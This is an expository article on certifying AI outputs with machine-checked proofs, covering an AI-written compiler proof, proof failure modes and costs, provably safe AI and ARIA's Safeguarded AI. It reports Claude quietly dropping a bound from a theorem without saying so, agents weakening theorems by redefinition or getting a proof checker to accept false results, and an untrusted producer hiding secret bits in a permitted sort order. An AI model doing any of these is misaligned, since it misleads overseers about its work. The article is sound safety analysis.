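The theorem treats all numbers as exact, so tests have to cover rounding and overflow. The model assumes unlimited memory, so the theorem does not rule out writes outside the agreed buffers. The proofs for the 1996 packet filters had to rule out such writes. LARK also rejects programs that use certain features, including atomic operations and some common 8- and 16-bit number formats.

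### A compiler pass in four days

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Code prove correct one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own programming language. The pass names every intermediate result, for example turning f(g(x)) into "let a = g(x), let b = f(a), return b". The theorem is that if a source program finishes with some value, the translated program finishes with a corresponding value.

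Experts had needed several months to prove a related pass correct, and Paraskevopoulou had abandoned a manual proof of this one. Claude Opus 4.6 first tried to complete the abandoned proof and got stuck. It then started over, using the related proof as a template, and finished in about 96 hours. The paper's text gives the length as about 6,000 lines of Rocq, but its detailed count is 7,783. The related proof has 5,294 lines.

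Paraskevopoulou divided the work into phases, chose which case to tackle next, and sometimes explained the reasoning in English. The model's first version of the main theorem was too weak to prove by induction, and it fixed this only after Paraskevopoulou pointed it out. The model did worst on the simplest part of the proof, where Paraskevopoulou had to fix two proof commands near the end by hand. The 96 hours is elapsed time, and nobody recorded how much of it Paraskevopoulou spent supervising.

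The proof left out programs that run forever. The usual method for covering them requires the translation to run for at least as many steps as the source, but one simple function call takes three steps in the source and only two in the translation. Claude first removed this bound from the theorem without reporting it, and later identified the obstacle. Paraskevopoulou noticed the removal when a later theorem needed the bound. In the essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Paraskevopoulou reports that AI models have since extended the proof to programs that run forever, again with some difficulty.

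### Failures and their remedies

The consumer can easily prevent a weakened theorem like this one by keeping its own copy of the original and comparing the two, but the comparison has to include definitions. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives an example in which a theorem claims that a number is the greatest in a set. If the model redefines "greatest" to mean "is a member", the theorem looks the same but no longer requires the other members to be smaller. Lwin's system rejects new definitions that change what a name in the theorem refers to.

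Comparison doesn't help if the model wrote the specification. In Ye et al.'s original test, only 52.3% of o3's specifications were both sound and complete. The remedy is to test the specification before proving a program against it. For Lean4Commit0, Li and colleagues ran the original libraries to confirm that each specification accepted the results, then introduced errors into the libraries. The specifications rejected 98.6% of the faulty versions.

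Even a correct specification often omits speed. A program whose running time grows exponentially with its input can satisfy the specifications in VERINA and AlgoVeri, so Li and colleagues gave their models instructions about speed. Another remedy is to prove a slow, simple program correct, then have an agent replace it with a faster one and prove the two equivalent. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports 156 verified improvements on the 189 VERINA tasks.

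Placeholders and added axioms are easier to catch, because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, including those inherited from other files. Lwin tested agents on 100 theorems from 11 software projects. Several configurations proved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, but only 88 to 96 of each configuration's proofs relied solely on Lean's three standard axioms. The rest used lemmas from the original projects that contained placeholders or trusted the result of running compiled code. The agents had not cheated, but a consumer who wants a complete proof would still have to reject those proofs.

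A model may also fail to prove that a correct program is correct. In LARK, every model failed on one of the twelve single operations in all three languages, although the theorem appeared to be true. The producer can restart, try to prove the theorem false, or change the program. Restarting from saved work raised Eureka's success rate across eight benchmarks from 83.4% to 94.2%.

Long searches can be expensive, partly because the model receives the earlier conversation again at each turn. Providers charge much less for repeated text, which made up 97% of Eureka's tokens but only 20% of its cost. Planning also helps. On the hardest quarter of its tasks, P³ cost 3–40% less than the cheaper alternative. Spending limits are still necessary, since 27% of Eureka's total cost was spent on tasks it never solved.

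### What a proof costs now

Writing proofs for short programs now costs almost nothing. Including failures, Ganguly and colleagues spent an average of 6 cents per task on VERINA, 9 cents on AlgoVeri and 10 cents on NTP4VC, at DeepSeek's list prices. Lwin's 100 theorems from existing projects cost about 60 cents to $3.50 each in the configurations that proved them all. A GPU program can cost $100 or more, and a compiler pass took days of computing and an expert's attention. Both are still far less than the three person-years spent on CompCert or the roughly 20 spent on the seL4 proofs.

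Loops still take up much of the proof effort. In the successful AutoSpec proofs, the largest 10% of theorems contained almost half of the proof steps, and most of these theorems concerned loops, recursion and invariants. But an AI model can now find the invariants that Necula and Lee called their main obstacle. Claude's no-crash proofs for 123 libraries show that it can do this at scale, but models can't yet reliably find the invariants needed to prove that a library does everything it is meant to do. On Lean4Commit0, the best agent failed on more than three-quarters of the libraries with a budget of $30 for each.

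The effort needed to decide what to prove has fallen much less. Someone has to describe each new GPU language in Lean before LARK can use it. Li and Wang wrote the AutoSpec specifications by hand, and these average 87 lines for programs that average 171 lines.

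## Which outputs of AI systems can be certified this way?

Besides programs and proofs, AI models now produce advice, plans and actions such as payments. The systems described so far suggest four conditions that an output must meet before anyone can certify it:

- **It has a formal meaning.** Necula and Lee could prove things about machine code because their abstract machine defined what each instruction does.
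- **Someone can state the desired property.** The policy for packet filters lists the memory a filter may read and write. Nobody has a comparable definition of good advice.
- **A proof exists and someone can find it.** A false property has no proof, and a true one may be too hard to prove. Alive2 ran out of time on thousands of optimised functions, most of them probably correct.
- **The consumer can afford to check the proof.** Checking a packet filter took a millisecond or two, but the verified checker for the Pythagorean triples needed 2,608 days of processor time.

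### Six outputs

| Output | What a certificate can establish | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof in Lean | The theorem follows from Lean's axioms | None, once someone has found the proof |
| Sorting routine | The result is in order and has the same items as the input | None |
| Compiler optimisation | The new code does only what the old code allows | Sometimes nobody can find the proof |
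| An agent's database change | The records still obey the database's rules | Nobody can state what the user wanted in terms of the records |
| Medical recommendation | The dose is within a published limit for the recorded weight | Nobody can state formally that the treatment will help this patient |
| Weights of a trained model | A small network's output stays within given bounds | Nobody can define "harmless", and proofs about large networks are very hard to find |

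For the database change, suppose an AI agent wants to move £50 from account a to account b. The bank's rules are that a transfer must not change the total and that no balance may fall below zero. Working backwards from these rules gives two conditions on the balances before the transfer:

(a − 50) + (b + 50) = a + b

a − 50 ≥ 0

The equation is always true, and the inequality is true if account a contains at least £50. If it contains £80, two agents could each read that balance and prove their own £50 transfer is allowed, but the two transfers together would leave the account at −£20. The database must therefore check each proof against the balance at the moment of the change. For one transfer, it could test the balance directly, as ordinary databases do. A proof is more useful when an agent writes a program that will make millions of changes. In either case, the certificate does not show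 that the customer wanted to pay b.

Suppose an AI system recommends a 600-milligram dose of a drug that a guideline limits to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If the patient's record gives a weight of 70 kilograms, a checker can confirm that the dose is below the limit of 700 milligrams. But if the patient really weighs 50 kilograms, the limit is 500 milligrams, so the dose is too high even though the certificate is valid. Proving that the drug will help would require an accurate formal model of the disease and the patient's body, which nobody has.

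The weights of a trained model do have an exact formal meaning, because they define a function made up of ordinary arithmetic. Take a network with two units that computes

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Suppose a neural network outputs 0 for x below 0, x for x between 0 and 1, and 1 for larger x. We can prove that its output always lies between 0 and 1 by checking each combination of active and inactive units. A network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and although provers can deal with many at once, large networks remain out of reach for most properties. Even with a perfect prover, someone would have to define "never gives dangerous advice", and no one could prove this of a model that occasionally gives such advice.

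One way around this is to replace the network with a program. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a system that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program to do the same task. Tegmark's team then used Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof covers the Python program, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run that instead of the network.

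### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using proof-carrying code to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. In their plan, neural networks discover algorithms and knowledge, which AI then writes out as ordinary programs with proofs. The networks themselves would mostly not run in the finished system, because their workings are too messy to verify.

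The consumer would often be hardware. Graphics processors would run only programs with a proof that they meet a specification. Drones and DNA synthesizers would operate only after a secure chip had checked a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro call such a hardware-enforced rule a *provable contract*. They argue that these contracts would stop a terrorist at every stage of a virus attack, from designing the virus to dispersing it.

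The proposal depends on proofs being trustworthy no matter who produces them: "Even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem." A correct checker guarantees this, but in August 2026 an OpenAI agent got Lean's official kernel checker to accept proofs of "false".

Their examples also vary greatly in difficulty. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This is a property of software, although a system proven to have it would still let in someone with a stolen password. The claim that a new molecule is safe for humans is about biology, so proving it requires a formal description of biology.

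### Certificates about the physical world

The design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes a separate *world model*, a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

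Suppose an AI model controls the drain of a water tank that overflows above 10 metres. Treating each minute as one step, the three parts might be:

- **World model.** Rain raises the level by at most 1 metre a minute, and the open drain lowers it by 2.
- **Specification.** The level never goes above 10 metres.
- **Certificate.** A proof that the level never goes above 7 metres if it starts there or lower and the drain is open whenever the level is above 6.

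If the level is at most 6 metres, it is at most 7 metres a minute later. If it is between 6 and 7 metres, the drain is open, so a minute later it is at most 7 + 1 − 2 = 6 metres. So "the level is at most 7 metres" works like a loop invariant. The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as a simple program opens the drain above 6 metres whenever the network fails to.

The world model allows any amount of rain up to 1 metre a minute instead of predicting how much will fall, and the proof covers every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, by specifying a range of possible behaviour and proving the system safe for all of it.

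They also show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps is true in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

When ε is 1 in 1,000, this is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. A short guarantee that operators must renew is therefore more reliable than one meant to last indefinitely. However, the proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from evidence about the world.

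A guarantee can fall short of a complete proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Fuzzing reaches at most level 7, even if it would eventually cover every input. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can also calculate how much it has not yet covered.

### Safeguarded AI

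Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a certificate. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes such a certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine research teams were to develop methods for the programme's applications, which included energy networks and clinical trials.

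ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI models and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress. The gatekeeper was meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but by then highly capable models with dangerous uses were openly available. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser.

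As of December 2026, ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to write proofs that would otherwise take too much work. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group will attack each finished system. The planned tools include a database that can require a proof with each change and checks only what the change affects. The programme ends in late 2027.

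ARIA's change of course moves the programme towards software, where the four conditions are easiest to meet. The change did not follow a failed attempt to certify a national power grid, so it is not evidence that such certificates are impossible. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics doubt that anyone can build trustworthy models for the dangers that worry people most. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. To predict what a new virus would do, such a system would need a model of the virus, the human body and the course of the infection. In 2022 a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple bacterium, while a human body has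 tens of trillions of cells. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed measurements of a particular body to start from. Checking a sequence against a list of known pathogens is much easier, but it would not catch a new virus.

People's behaviour is at least as hard to model. If the model includes everything readers could do with a chatbot's answer, almost no useful answer is provably harmless. If it includes only some actions, some reader will probably do something it leaves out. Rainfall has a plausible upper limit, but nobody knows a comparable limit for what people might do with information.

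Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can inspect and challenge an explicit assumption, but the assumption may still be false.

They also argue that an AI system would need an accurate picture of the world to carry out complicated, dangerous plans, so if AI becomes that dangerous, accurate models must be possible. Such models might still not be good enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every plan the system might follow, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one. The attacker's knowledge may also be encoded in a neural network, and the consumer needs a model that people can audit.

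The case for certifying outputs this way is stronger in narrow domains. Engineers already write formal models for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they understand well. Specifying a whole system instead of its parts can also help. Nobody can formally define what counts as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to define.

A narrow system can also monitor its own assumptions. Suppose the water tank has a gauge that opens an emergency drain after any minute in which the rain exceeds 1 metre, and the two drains together remove 4 metres a minute. With 3 metres of rain a minute, the level rises from 7 metres to 8 in the first minute, and the emergency drain then brings it back to 7. With 5 metres of rain a minute, the level reaches 10 after one minute and 11 after two, so the tank overflows. Monitoring works only if the backup can still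 prevent the harm after the monitor detects the problem. A chatbot's developer may never learn that someone has misused the chatbot's advice, or may learn too late to act.

The proof also has to be about the system that people actually use. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the consumer computed the verification condition from the same program it was about to run. The owner of a DNA synthesiser cannot do this for the machine's wiring, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot see which program is producing the answers. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem and mentions supply-chain security and confidential computing as possible sources of solutions. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verified hardware, but then the consumer has to trust that the factory built it as designed.

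Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and favours a mixture of methods, but objects that many papers claim far too much for it. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a mixture, including ordinary testing. The two sides disagree mainly about how far proofs can extend beyond software.

### Certificates around a language model

Two proposals from 2026 certify something narrower, so they don't need a model of the world. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes *proof-carrying output*. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a computer can decide. An answer y to the inputs x complies if φ(x, y) = 1, and the AI model must supply a proof of this with its answer.

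Suppose the tax is 20% of any income above £10,000. For an income of £30,000, the model can prove that the tax is £4,000. If the taxpayer left out £5,000 of income, the tax should be £5,000, but the proof is still valid for the figures supplied. A signature on the income statement would not correct the omission. Avni and colleagues explicitly exclude the authenticity of inputs, the correctness of the rule and free-form prose from their guarantee.

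For such a simple rule, the consumer could just calculate the tax, so the proof adds little. The record-keeping adds more, and Avni and colleagues call it their main contribution to security. Before acting on an answer, the user commits to the question, rule, answer, proof, time and checker version on an append-only ledger. The proof stays secret until an audit, and the commitment prevents the user from later denying that they relied on the answer. Their other examples are driving rules and the transparency of recommendations. A proof about driving covers signals over a limited period, such as the distance to the car ahead, so it does not help if the sensor missed a car.

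The other proposal uses Lean to certify the deterministic steps around a language model, while the model remains untrusted. For example, a program can remove from a draft answer every claim marked as unsupported by the retrieved documents, and Lean can prove that the program never lets such a claim through. But a model or a person still has to decide whether a passage supports a claim, and the theorem assumes that these decisions are right. If a model mistakenly marks a wrong dose as supported by a medical article, the dose stays in the answer.

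The same approach can certify an agent's actions with preconditions and postconditions. A certificate might show that deleting one file leaves all the others unchanged, but it would not show whether the user wanted to keep that file.

### What the producer can still choose

Usually many outputs meet a specification, and the producer chooses among them. Two numbers have only one greatest common divisor, so a wrong or malicious program that must output it has no choice. Suppose instead that a consumer asks for a list of people sorted by surname, and ten of them have the surname Smith. The specification allows the Smiths to appear in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. The producer could put a favoured person first, or use the order to send 21 bits of secret information to an accomplice who sees the list, since 2²¹ is about 2.1 million. If the specification also requires people with the same surname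 to be sorted by date of birth, and no two of them share one, only one order is allowed.

A consumer who does not trust the producer should plan for the worst output that the specification allows. Suppose an AI agent that buys office supplies must prove that each order costs at most £100 and goes to an approved supplier. It can still buy things nobody needs, always choose the most expensive approved supplier, or place 1,000 orders for a total of £100,000. A monthly budget would limit the total, but the agent could still spend it on things nobody needs.

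*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* considers AI agents that copy skills from one another as program modules, without trusting the source. A proof of isolation ensures that a new module cannot interfere directly with the rest of the agent, but the module may still give wrong answers. Ruling those out requires a proof of functional correctness, and ruling out timing leaks requires a separate specification.

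Harm to other systems is harder to rule out. A program that sends only valid requests could still trigger a bug in another company's server. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every server the program might contact, along with any bugs in it that nobody has found.

A capable producer makes gaps in the specification more dangerous because it can search for outputs that exploit them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally correlates with safety may stop doing so once an AI system optimises for it. They therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the specification itself gives it no reason to push the measure further. Even then, a producer trained or instructed to pursue another goal can still choose the passing output that best serves that goal.
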